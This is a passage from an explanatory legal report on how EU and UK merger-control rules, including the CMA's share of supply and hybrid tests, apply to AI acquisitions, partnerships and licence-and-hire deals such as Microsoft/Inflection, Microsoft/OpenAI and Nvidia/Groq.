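The judges' question suggests the court might instead decide that Italy's jurisdiction was a matter for the Italian courts and that Nvidia, having not challenged the call-in there, could not contest it in Luxembourg. Buyers would then have to challenge each call-in in the country that made it, probably while the Commission was already reviewing the deal. The ruling would also leave the larger question about vague powers partly open. Whatever the General Court decides, the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law, so a final answer may be years away.

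### After closing: the rule in Towercast

Authorities can still use the law against abuse of dominance after an unreviewed deal has closed. The idea dates from 1973, when the Court of Justice accepted that Continental Can, a US packaging group, could abuse a dominant position by buying a competitor. The court still annulled the Commission's decision because the Commission had defined the market badly. After the EU adopted its merger regulation, many lawyers thought that merger control had replaced this use of the abuse rules.

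*Towercast* showed that it had not. In 2016 TDF, the dominant company in transmitting French digital television, bought a smaller rival, Itas. The deal was below the French and EU thresholds, and nobody referred it under Article 22. Towercast, another competitor, complained that the purchase was an abuse of dominance. The French authority rejected the complaint because it thought only merger rules could apply. On 16 March 2023 the Court of Justice disagreed, because the ban on abuse comes from the EU treaty and an ordinary regulation cannot remove it.

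For a dominant buyer to break the rule, its purchase must do more than strengthen it; the purchase must leave only companies whose behaviour depends on the buyer. That could happen if the buyer takes over its last serious competitor, but it is unlikely in most AI deals. A dominant chip maker that buys a software company or model platform doesn't remove a rival in chips, so an authority would have to show that the purchase itself made rival chip makers dependent on the buyer.

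The EU Merger Regulation also excludes the Commission's usual procedure for enforcing the abuse rules against mergers, so in practice the power belongs to national authorities. Belgium's has been the most active. According to Weil, it has investigated the telecoms company Proximus over its purchase of the internet provider EDPnet, and later a combination of two of the country's main flour suppliers. Both deals were between local competitors. To undo a worldwide takeover between two American companies this way, a national authority would have to prove dominance and the required degree of harm, then defend an order to break up a business that the buyer might already have absorbed.

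### The duty to report under the Digital Markets Act

An authority can call in or refer a deal only if it knows about the deal. Since 2023 the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, has partly addressed this problem. It applies to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers because many businesses reach their customers through them. By 2024 the gatekeepers were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

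Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to tell the Commission about any planned merger in which the target provides digital services or enables the collection of data, even if no merger law requires a filing. The gatekeeper must report the deal after signing and before closing. It must state the companies' EU and worldwide turnover, their fields of activity, the price, the reasons for the deal and the member states concerned. If the target runs a platform service that the Act covers, the gatekeeper must also report that service's turnover and user numbers. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for failing to report. The EU now receives this information for each deal, whereas the FTC needed a special order to learn about ten years of unreported acquisitions by five companies.

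The report does not give the Commission the power to review the deal. The Commission passes the information to the national authorities, which may use it to make a request under Article 22. The legislators agreed on this arrangement in 2022, when the Commission still accepted requests from any member state. Since *Illumina/GRAIL*, the information is useful mainly to states that can review the deal themselves, such as those with a call-in power. A short summary does not necessarily start the 15 working days for making a request, because under the *Brasserie Nationale* ruling an authority must have enough information to assess the conditions for a referral.

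The duty also depends on the buyer. Most of the large American technology companies must report their purchases of AI start-ups, but Nvidia does not have to, because selling chips is not one of the platform services that can make a company a gatekeeper.

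## The United Kingdom's tests

The UK's tests are more flexible than the EU's, and the dispute over Article 22 does not affect them. But companies often cannot tell in advance whether the CMA could review their deal.

### Voluntary filing and the four-month limit

Filing is voluntary for most companies, so those with a plainly harmless deal can close it without filing. CMA staff open a case on an unreported deal if they see a reasonable chance that an investigation would lead to an in-depth inquiry. They then send the companies questions or invite them to file.

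A company that would rather not file can send the CMA a short briefing paper explaining why the deal needs no review. According to the law firm Davis Polk, companies increasingly use these papers to argue that a deal in a global market does not need a British review. The CMA generally considers a briefing paper only after the companies have signed the deal, according to the Department for Business and Trade's consultation *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026). A buyer still deciding whether to make an offer therefore has to rely on its lawyers' guess.

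The CMA normally has four months from closing to send a completed deal to an in-depth inquiry. If the companies kept the deal quiet, the four-month period starts only when the main facts become public or someone tells the CMA. Under its guidance, the CMA normally treats a deal as public if the British national or trade press has covered it and the buyer has publicised it, usually with a press release on its own website. The public must be able to learn who the companies are and whether the deal has closed. When the American company Ecolab bought Holchem, its press release wrongly indicated that the deal was still pending, so the release did not start the four-month period.

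The time limit for authorities to act is easier to start in the UK than in the EU. Under the *Brasserie Nationale* ruling, a company in the EU has to send an authority the facts itself to start it.

If an American cloud company closes its purchase of an AI start-up on 1 March and publicises it properly, the CMA has until 1 July to refer the deal. Its preliminary talks and first phase can each take 40 working days, which together use up to 16 of the about 17 weeks available. If CMA staff notice the deal only in April, they no longer have time for both at full length. They can shorten the investigation or agree on an extension with the companies. The CMA can also extend the limit itself if a company fails to answer a formal request for information on time.

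During those months the buyer could dismiss staff, move customers and combine the two companies' code. To prevent this, the CMA can issue an initial enforcement order, as it did to Facebook over Giphy. It can do so before its formal investigation begins, and it can also make the buyer reverse steps already taken. Because the buyer cannot use the company as planned while the order lasts, a buyer that expects objections has good reason to file before closing, although the law does not require it.

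### The three tests

A deal that counts as a merger must also meet one of three tests in section 23 of the Enterprise Act before the CMA can review it. The tests' current figures apply to deals that closed on or after 1 January 2025 and to pending deals whose formal first phase began on or after that date, according to the CMA's *Mergers guidance on jurisdiction and procedure* (2025).

| Test | UK turnover | Share of supply in the UK | Other condition |
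|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | target: more than £100 million | none | none |
| Share of supply | at least one company: more than £10 million | together at least 25% | the merger must increase the share |
| Hybrid | one company: more than £350 million | the same company: at least 33% | the other company has a link to the UK |

Until 2022, the UK also had special thresholds for targets in certain sensitive fields, including AI. Parliament removed them when it moved security cases into a separate regime under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, so AI deals now face the same competition tests as other deals.

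### The turnover test

The turnover test is the only one of the three that companies can check from accounts alone. It covers the target's sales to customers in the UK, regardless of the buyer's size. Parliament raised the threshold from £70 million to £100 million in January 2025, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

Suppose an American software group that has never sold anything in the UK buys an American AI developer. If British customers paid the developer £120 million last year, the CMA can review the deal. If they paid £95 million, the deal fails this test, even if the price is $10 billion. The CMA normally uses the latest published accounts. It uses newer figures if the company has since bought or sold a business, but usually not if it has only won or lost individual customers.

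When two companies form a joint venture, the CMA adds up the turnover of the businesses they contribute. Two American companies would therefore meet the turnover test if they contributed AI units with UK turnover of £60 million and £50 million.

### The share of supply test

Under the second test, the companies must supply or buy the same kind of goods or services, and together they must have at least 25% of the UK total after the deal. The merger must also increase the share, but any increase is enough. If an American company with 24% of the UK supply of AI translation software buys an American rival with 2%, the deal meets the test. It would also meet the test if the buyer had 40% and the rival had 0.1%. But the CMA cannot use this test if the company buys a chip or data supplier and the two have no activity in common.

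Small mergers are exempt from this test if no company involved has a UK turnover of more than £10 million. In an ordinary acquisition, the CMA checks the buyer's and the target's turnover separately. If a start-up with UK turnover of £8 million buys one with £6 million, the deal is exempt even if together they supply 80% of the transcription software that British courts use. If a large American cloud company buys either start-up, the exemption does not apply because the buyer's own UK turnover exceeds £10 million.

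The Act largely leaves it to the CMA to choose the category in which it measures the companies' share against the 25% threshold. The CMA can use any reasonable description of goods or services, including a narrow one that isn't a market in the economic sense. For example, two companies might have 6% of all UK sales of AI transcription software but 30% of the sales to hospitals. If the CMA is worried about hospitals, it can use the 30% share.

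The CMA can also choose how to measure the share. The Act lists value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers, and also allows "some other criterion, of whatever nature". When the Swiss drug company Roche bought Spark Therapeutics, an American developer of gene therapies, the CMA counted employees, because the competition at issue was still in research and development. It also counted the companies' patents as an alternative measure.

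The companies need a 25% share only in "a substantial part" of the UK, which the House of Lords took to mean an area of enough size, character and importance to be worth investigating. The area need not be continuous, so the CMA can combine separate towns.

The CMA has used this freedom in several deals between American companies. It treated Visa and Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, as supplying the same thing because their services had enough functions in common. It found enough overlap between Google and the data company Looker because they competed at one level of the supply chain, even though they were also partly supplier and customer. For IBM's purchase of HashiCorp, it grouped tools that set up and configure computing infrastructure into a single category to establish jurisdiction, then examined each kind of tool separately when it assessed competition.

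### Sabre and Farelogix

The CMA went furthest with this test when Sabre, an American travel-technology company, tried to buy its American rival Farelogix. Both sold software to airlines. According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Sabre Corporation v Competition and Markets Authority* (2021), the CMA expected harm in the worldwide markets for merchandising software, which airlines use to put together and sell their offers, and distribution software, which carries those offers to sellers such as travel agents.

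The CMA saw Farelogix as an innovative competitor and thought that without it there would be less innovation and possibly higher prices in the medium to long term. Airlines had complained about the merger. The US Department of Justice had also sued to block the merger but lost in court, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's commentary, *Court confirms wide scope of share of supply jurisdictional test*. The CMA prohibited the deal on 9 April 2020.

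Farelogix's UK turnover was far too low for the turnover test. Freshfields' *The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal confirms the CMA's broad discretion* (2021) describes its sales there as "very limited and indirect". The CMA therefore relied on the share of supply test. Farelogix had an agreement with a UK-based airline to connect its computer system to the airline's. The CMA counted this as a service supplied in the UK, which increased Sabre's share.

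The companies abandoned the deal in 2020, and Accelya bought Farelogix instead, according to Competition Policy International's *UK court dismisses Sabre's challenge of CMA decision*. Sabre still appealed to the tribunal. It first challenged both the CMA's jurisdiction and its findings on competition, but later argued only about jurisdiction, according to Travolution's *Block to Sabre's acquisition of Farelogix upheld on appeal*.

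On 21 May 2021 the tribunal unanimously dismissed the case. Its reasoning, which the CMA now cites throughout its guidance, settled several points:

- The CMA has broad discretion over the category of goods or services and over the criteria that separate one category from another. It may group products by what they do for the customer.
- The agreement with the airline, taken together with the surrounding arrangements, was a supply of services to a customer in the UK.
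- A contractual right to payment is enough to measure a supply by its value.
- The increase in the share has no minimum size, and the CMA does not always have to put a number on it.

The tribunal did require the overlap between the companies to create enough prospect of a competition concern to be worth investigating, so the CMA cannot rely on an unrelated product that both happen to sell. This limit is weak, since the CMA has little reason to pursue a deal that does not worry it. After *Sabre*, a company that already supplies a quarter of some good or service in the UK has to assume the CMA can review its purchase of any rival with even one British customer.

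Andrea Coscelli, then the CMA's chief executive, defended the result on the grounds that both companies offered important services to British businesses and that less competition between them could have hurt British consumers. He argued that this was true regardless of the companies' nationality or the size of Farelogix's British revenue. On this argument, the CMA has jurisdiction because it expects harm, much as the European court reasoned in *Gencor*. Companies that disagree with the CMA about the harm will find it hard to predict that it has jurisdiction.

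### The hybrid test

The share of supply test is flexible, but it still requires the two companies to do something in common. It can therefore miss vertical or conglomerate mergers, in which a company buys a supplier, a customer or the maker of a related product. It can also miss killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a start-up that might have become a rival but may not supply anything yet. According to Elliott and colleagues, the UK added the hybrid test to cover both kinds of deal.

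One company must have both at least 33% of the supply or purchase of some category of goods or services in the UK and a UK turnover of more than £350 million. The CMA can choose the category as freely as under the share of supply test, but the companies' activities need not overlap and the merger need not increase the share. The category can differ from the one in which the CMA expects harm. It can be an input to the affected market, or a product that the buyer might sell together with the target's.

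The other company needs only a link to the UK, and any of three will do:

- It is a UK company or partnership, or carries on any of its activities through one.
- It carries on at least part of its activities in the UK.
- It supplies goods or services to someone in the UK, directly or indirectly, whether or not anyone pays.

The second link is especially easy to establish. The CMA's examples include an office, intellectual property rights, a regulatory approval, and products the company makes available to UK consumers. A company that has sold nothing in the UK can still have the link if it has taken a preparatory step there towards selling.

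Suppose an American cloud company rents out 35% of the AI computing power that British customers use, and has a UK turnover of £2 billion. It buys an American start-up whose free tool tests AI models for errors. The start-up has no revenue, and its only connection with the UK is the 3,000 British developers who use the tool. The deal fails the share of supply test because the two companies do not compete, and it fails the turnover test because the start-up's turnover is below £100 million. It meets the hybrid test because the buyer's share and turnover are large enough and the start-up supplies a service in the UK. It would fail the hybrid test if the buyer's highest share in any reasonable category were 30%, or if the start-up had no link to the UK.

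The hybrid test's conditions fit the largest technology companies well, although the Act does not mention such companies and a supermarket chain could also meet the test. Large technology companies tend to have high shares in one activity and buy small companies in neighbouring ones, and many of their targets have users long before they have sales. To review Meta's purchase of Giphy under the older test, the CMA had to find a service that both companies supplied, and it used GIF searches. Under the hybrid test, Meta's position in social media and Giphy's free service would probably have been enough.

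The law does not require the buyer to be the larger company, but it usually is when this test applies, because a target with a UK turnover above £350 million would already meet the turnover test. A share of purchases also counts, so a cloud company that buys a third of the AI chips sold in the UK could meet the 33% condition through those purchases alone.

The hybrid test fits poorly with the International Competition Network's advice not to rely on the buyer's local business alone, because the target's required UK link can be as small as one British patent, which adds little. But the network was mainly concerned about needless filings, and the hybrid test creates no duty to file; it only lets the CMA act. According to Davis Polk, the CMA's merger intelligence staff actively check whether deals meet the test.

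### Proposals to narrow the tests

Business groups have complained about the UK's tests for years, and in 2025 the government became more sympathetic. At the start of the year, ministers unexpectedly replaced the CMA's chair (Giles and Daniels, 2026, *Pushing ahead*). In March, the government promised to consult on changes to the law as part of a plan to make regulation friendlier to growth.

The CMA acted first, consulting in June 2025 on revised guidance for both the share of supply test and material influence, according to Ashurst's *CMA consults on further reform to UK merger procedure guidelines* (2025). It published the result in October. For share of supply, it now undertakes to use only the measures named in the Act in a typical case. It considers a shareholding of less than 25% or a single board seat unlikely to establish material influence without other factors. The CMA can depart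 from the guidance if it has a reasonable justification.

The Department for Business and Trade published its own proposals in January 2026. It wants to keep voluntary filing but thinks the tests are "too open". It would delete the words "some other criterion, of whatever nature" for both the share of supply test and the share condition in the hybrid test. The CMA could then measure shares only by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers.

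For material influence, the law would contain a closed list of factors:

- shareholdings or voting rights above a threshold, for example 15%, or smaller ones combined with other factors;
- seats on the board or the right to appoint directors;
- special voting rights or vetoes over strategic decisions;
- access to confidential strategic information; and
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements.

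Ministers could amend both lists later. They would also keep the old, open-ended tests for their own public-interest interventions, so a deal could count as a merger for a minister but not for the CMA.

The change to the share of supply test would limit how the CMA measures a share, but not how it chooses the category, where most of its freedom lies. In *Sabre*, the tribunal accepted a measure based on value, which would still be allowed. In the Roche case, the CMA would have lost its patent count but kept its count of employees. In the Giphy case, it could have tried to treat searches as a quantity. So the change alone might not have kept the CMA out of any of the three cases.

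The department says much the same of its proposal on material influence, which would put into law the factors the CMA already considers. The last factor listed is broad enough to cover most partnerships between a cloud company and an AI developer. According to Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), the current test in practice already covers most stakes of 25% or more, and smaller ones that come with rights such as a board seat.

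Responses to the consultation followed the respondents' interests. The CMA welcomed the proposals as refinements and warned that more sweeping changes would themselves create uncertainty. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advises merging companies, said the proposals were a step in the right direction but did not go far enough (*CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*). UK Private Capital, which represents investors, asked for a test based on market shares and for the EU's higher standard of decisive influence. The consumer group Which? (2026) thought several of the proposals lacked supporting evidence.

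In May 2026 the government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws. The bill is meant to make it clearer whether the CMA is likely to review a merger, according to HSF Kramer's *King's Speech* (2026). Its wording is not settled. At the end of October the Department for Business and Trade was still analysing responses to the consultation that Keir Starmer's government ran before leaving office. Until Parliament passes a new law, the tests in the table above apply.

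### Predictability or reach

Cleary Gottlieb argues that the CMA has stretched its tests to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK, and that businesses have lost confidence in the system as a result. The complaint has a basis, because an American buyer can find its target's UK turnover in the accounts but cannot calculate its share of a category that the CMA has not yet chosen. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the Commission's jurisdiction in *Illumina/GRAIL* over a similar problem.

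The argument for open tests is that companies can design deals around fixed ones. In the United States, they can choose a non-exclusive licence, which needs no filing. Microsoft's deal with Inflection escaped review in the EU, but the CMA could examine it. To apply the share of supply test, the CMA also counted the supplies of a third company over which one of the two had material influence. Critics can cite this step as evidence of how far the test stretches, while defenders can cite it as evidence that the test works.

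Companies probably avoid review deliberately less often than this argument suggests, at least where the test is turnover, because few start-ups would give up British sales to do so. The bigger weakness of fixed figures is that they measure what mattered when legislators chose them. Farelogix and Giphy fell below a turnover threshold without hiding anything, because their business models brought in little or no British revenue. Legislators can update a figure or add a test, but the UK did not add the hybrid test until 2025, long after the large technology companies had made most of the purchases that prompted it.

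Voluntary filing also makes open tests more workable. If companies had to file whenever they might have 25% of some category, they would have to file almost every deal or risk a fine for guessing wrong. In the UK, a company that guesses wrong has broken no law, and most deals never attract the CMA's attention. The few buyers whose deals do can face a heavy burden, because the deal may already have closed.

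Buyers covered by the hybrid test are mostly easy to identify. A company knows whether its UK turnover exceeds £350 million and roughly whether it leads in any line of business, so Microsoft or Google can assume that the CMA can review nearly any purchase of a start-up with British users. Mid-sized buyers face more uncertainty under the share of supply test, since the £10 million exemption protects only very small companies. An answer from the CMA before signing might help them more than a shorter list of ways to measure a share.

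## When a licence, a hire or a minority stake counts as a merger

Thresholds matter only if the deal legally counts as a merger. A cloud company can take over most of a start-up's work by hiring its staff, or make a start-up depend on it for money and computing power, without buying the company. The American test is what the buyer acquires, the EU test is who controls the business afterwards, and the UK test is whether two businesses have stopped being separate. A deal can therefore count as a merger in the UK without requiring a filing in the US.

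### What each system looks for

The HSR Act covers shares only if they are "voting securities", which let the holder vote for directors. An investor can buy non-voting shares at any price without filing. If it buys notes that it can exchange for voting shares, it may have to file, but only when it exchanges them. A purely passive investor can also hold up to 10% of the voting shares without filing.

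Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies even if the buyer gains no control. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemical company du Pont had violated it by holding a 23% stake in General Motors, because the stake was likely to help du Pont sell its paints and fabrics to the carmaker. An American agency can therefore challenge a minority stake even if nobody had to report it.

Under EU law, a deal counts as a merger only if it brings a lasting change of control, whether through shares, contracts or assets. A minority shareholder has control if, for example, it can veto the company's budget or business plan, but not if it only has a right to be consulted. Under the Commission's 2008 notice on jurisdiction, a purchase of assets alone counts only if the assets form a business with a market presence and identifiable turnover. This can include patents that already earn licence fees but not a warehouse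 of unused servers.

In UK law, an "enterprise" is the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. Two enterprises "cease to be distinct" when they come under common ownership or control. The three levels of control are material influence over a company's policy, the power to decide that policy in practice, and a controlling interest. An investor that moves up a level creates a new merger that the CMA can review.

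Suppose an American cloud company lends $3 billion to an American model developer. The lender can convert the loan into a 15% non-voting stake, must be consulted on major decisions, and supplies nearly all the developer's computing power. The companies would not have to file anything in the United States. The European Commission would probably not find control, unless the cloud company could dictate the developer's strategy. The CMA might well find material influence, because a developer that cannot get computing power elsewhere has good reason to do what its supplier wants.

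### Microsoft and Inflection

The CMA, the Commission and the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, all applied their definitions to Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded Inflection in March 2022. It trained its own models and offered a free chatbot, Pi, which it designed as a friendly companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), its decision on the deal, Microsoft obtained:

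- almost all of Inflection's staff, under new contracts;
- a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property; and
- a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring, for which Microsoft paid.

Microsoft also increased an existing credit line to Inflection and agreed to let some of its new employees help Inflection with engineering for a transition period. The CMA redacted the number of staff and the sums from its published decision. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million.

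Microsoft told the CMA that it had not acquired a business. Each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and some staff had stayed or gone elsewhere. Microsoft said it had taken the licence only so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned Pi and its technology, which it could license to anyone.

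The legal dispute depended on a 2015 UK Supreme Court judgment about SeaFrance, a French ferry operator that had closed and dismissed its crews. Eurotunnel later bought its ships, and many of the old crew returned to work on them. The court upheld the finding that this was a merger. Under the judgment, a company acquires an enterprise if the assets are worth more to it because an earlier business had used them together, and if some of that business's activity continues. A company that buys equipment and recruits workers on the open market is only expanding.

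The CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired more than it could have assembled through ordinary recruitment. AI products go out of date quickly, so the people who keep improving them are the core of the business. Microsoft gained a team with established projects and ways of working, which could move straight to Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, and continue Inflection's work on consumer AI. The CMA thought the team and its know-how would have been enough even without the licence. Inflection needed its former engineers, by then at Microsoft, to help their replacements, which supports this view. Microsoft had also made its job offers conditional on the promise not to sue, which makes them look less like separate hires.

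The deal also had to meet one of the UK's jurisdictional tests. Inflection's UK turnover was too small, so the CMA used the share of supply test and counted UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft objected that Pi's users had stayed with Inflection, so no share had moved. The CMA replied that Pi's share just before the deal best showed the strength of the business Microsoft had taken over. Together the companies had 60% to 70% of visits, of which Inflection contributed no more than five percentage points. Most of Microsoft's share came from ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over its maker, OpenAI.

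The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Unlike many of its rivals, it had not built up or kept a large user base. Rivals told the CMA that they did not see Pi's emotional intelligence, its main selling point, as a serious threat, and they could easily have copied many of the features Inflection was developing. Inflection had only begun to offer its models to businesses, and none of the potential customers who had looked at them could name a feature that made them more attractive than established products.

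The CMA opened its formal first phase on 16 July, just before the ordinary four-month limit, and could continue only because the limit had been extended. Part of the extension was agreed, and the rest came because the companies failed to answer formal information requests on time.

The European Commission (2024) reasoned that Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, while Inflection had announced that it would switch to building AI products for companies. The Commission called this a "structural change in the market", and therefore a merger. In July 2024 it concluded that the deal met the conditions for a referral under Article 22, including the threat to competition, and invited member states to refer it. Less than two months later, the CMA found no realistic prospect of harm. The findings are compatible because a referral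 needs only a preliminary analysis, whereas the CMA had finished its first-phase investigation.

After the seven member states withdrew their referral requests because of *Illumina/GRAIL*, the Bundeskartellamt examined whether it could review the Inflection deal itself. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes the deal as a de facto takeover of Inflection. The price exceeded Germany's €400 million transaction value threshold, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users for the company's operations there to be substantial. The authority closed its case in November 2024.

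All three authorities therefore agreed that a mass hire with a non-exclusive licence can be a merger. The outcomes differed because each system required a different link to its territory. The EU thresholds depend on turnover, and Inflection had little. In Germany, users could have counted instead of turnover, but Inflection needed a substantial number of its own. In the UK, the CMA could add Inflection's users to those of Microsoft and OpenAI, so Inflection needed only a tiny number.

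Under the UK's newer hybrid test, Microsoft's own strength in the UK and Pi's availability there would probably be enough.

### Four partnerships that did not qualify

The CMA also examined four partnerships in which a large cloud company had invested in an AI developer. None qualified as a merger it could review, but the reasons differed.

| Partnership | Decision | Change of control | Turnover or share of supply test |
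|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | no material influence | not decisive |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | left open | neither met |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | no material influence | turnover not met, share left open |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | material influence since 2019, but no new level of control | left open |

Microsoft had made a small investment in Mistral, a French company. The CMA closed its inquiry into the partnership one day after formally opening it (*Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024). In its decision, the CMA explained that an agreement to supply computing power or distribute a developer's models can give a cloud company material influence if it makes the developer so dependent that the cloud company can sway the developer's commercial policy.

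Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, through notes convertible into non-voting shares in certain circumstances. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had become Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Amazon had a right to be consulted on important business decisions. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), these rights and contracts could in principle contribute to material influence. The CMA did not need to decide whether they did, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million then required, and the CMA could not find any category in which the two companies together had 25% of UK supply.

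That reason might not keep a similar deal out of review today. Amazon's UK turnover is far above £350 million. If it also supplied a third of some category of cloud services, the partnership could meet the hybrid test, and the CMA would have to decide whether Amazon had material influence.

Google had also invested in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and distributed its models. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* records that it considered Google's rights as an investor and how much its money, computing power and distribution mattered to Anthropic. It also searched the companies' internal documents for other ways Google might influence Anthropic and found none. Having two cloud companies as investors and suppliers probably made Anthropic less dependent on either. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation* reports that the CMA considered whether the companies' position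 as makers of two of the leading models worldwide could establish a share of supply, but did not need to decide.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had the strongest ties of the four. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and had for years been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. It also held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could use it too. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019.

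The CMA could no longer review that influence because its time limit had passed years earlier. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that its staff saw no reason to investigate in 2019, when AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing paper when it invested another $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA again did not investigate, because the new agreements did not seem to have changed Microsoft's level of influence. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gained the power to decide OpenAI's policy.

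The CMA began investigating in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to leave. The CMA found that Altman might not have returned without this support, but that Microsoft had not driven the events. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and a large majority of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back.

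OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it gave a different account, which covered Microsoft's position in five critical inputs. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its supply of computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI. It also found examples of OpenAI's independence, such as its success in raising money from new investors.

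In January 2025, 13 months into the investigation, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. It kept a right of first refusal over new computing capacity but let OpenAI build additional capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to go ahead with Stargate, a $100 billion data-centre project. The CMA relied particularly on these changes when it decided on 5 March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not control.

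The CMA said that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports criticism from the campaign group Foxglove. The decision exposes a gap in the UK's rules. An investor can gain influence while a start-up is too small to attract regulators' attention, and once the start-up is important, the CMA can act only if the investor's control rises to a higher level. But the investigation may have encouraged Microsoft to reduce its influence, and if Microsoft later gained control, the CMA could investigate that as a new merger.

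Other European authorities reached similar results. The Commission found that Microsoft's part in Altman's return and its temporary observer seat on OpenAI's board did not give it control, according to WilmerHale. German law, like UK law, covers influence short of control. LexBlog reports that the Bundeskartellamt found Microsoft had such influence over OpenAI, but that OpenAI's activities in Germany had not been substantial before 2023. The partnership therefore needed no filing, though the Bundeskartellamt said it would have to reassess the partnership if Microsoft's influence grew.

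### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia's deal with the chip start-up Groq tests how far American law can reach a licence-and-hire deal. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from Groq in December 2025 and also hired several Groq executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (Reuters, 2026) gives the price as $17 billion, while *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) gives it as $20 billion. Groq still operates independently, according to *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* (Free Press Journal).

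The New York Times reported on 9 September 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. The inquiry had begun shortly after the deal was announced, and the department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. According to Reuters, the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia called the deal an example of "the American system working as designed".

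Under the American rules on exclusive licences and on avoidance, Groq's survival helps Nvidia, provided Groq has kept enough staff to develop its technology and license it to others. Survival was less of an obstacle to finding a merger in Europe, where all three authorities found one in Inflection's case even though the company kept its technology and continued to run Pi.

A fine for failing to file would be small for Nvidia. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 a day, so a year's delay would cost about $19 million, or about 0.1% of the lower price reported for Groq. The department can still challenge the deal under Section 7, but it would have to prove that buying the rights and hiring the staff was likely to reduce competition substantially.

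European authorities can probably no longer examine the deal under merger law. If it closed soon after its announcement, the CMA's four-month limit expired in spring 2026 and Italy's six-month limit on calling in a deal expired in the summer.

Other companies made similar deals in 2025. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. In July Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought the rest of Windsurf a few days later. Taken alone, neither Meta's non-voting shares nor Google's non-exclusive licence would require an American filing. The agencies' request for comments of March 2026 could bring deals like Google's under the filing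 rules.

### Avoiding review, or ordinary business?

Critics argue that these deals transfer the most valuable parts of a start-up without transferring the company itself. Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, says that such hires are about "transferring the competitive potential of a target company to the buyer" (Bundeskartellamt). On this view, if authorities ignore them, the largest companies can easily avoid merger control.

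The payments in these deals support the critics. A company that recruits staff normally pays the staff, but here the start-up and often its investors also receive large sums. Investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September 2025, and a few months later Nvidia paid at least $17 billion for a licence that left Groq free to license the same technology to others. The price makes more sense if Nvidia was also paying for Groq's staff or for the loss of a rival. It may also reflect how much the technology could add to Nvidia's far larger business, which would be a normal reason to pay more than outside investors.

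Companies that make these deals argue that the deals are ordinary licensing and recruitment. Employees are free to resign, and California law voids most non-compete agreements. Microsoft told the CMA that hiring from other companies was important to a free and competitive labour market. If a start-up is struggling, a quick hire can save its team's work. Inflection had trouble attracting customers, and its deal with Microsoft let the team continue with Microsoft's resources while the company turned to business customers. In The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*, Amazon makes a similar case for minority investments, saying they help new competitors enter the market.

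Inflection's clearance shows that a licence-and-hire deal can be harmless, but it does not show that such deals should escape review, because the CMA needed jurisdiction to establish that Inflection was a weak competitor. The stronger objection to treating hires as mergers is that nobody can say exactly where recruiting ends and a merger begins. If a company hires 60 of a start-up's 70 engineers at once and licenses their work, the CMA would almost certainly treat what it acquired as an enterprise. If it hires ten engineers from different teams over two years, it is plainly recruiting. If it hires 25 engineers, including the founder and everyone who worked on the main product, lawyers could reasonably disagree.

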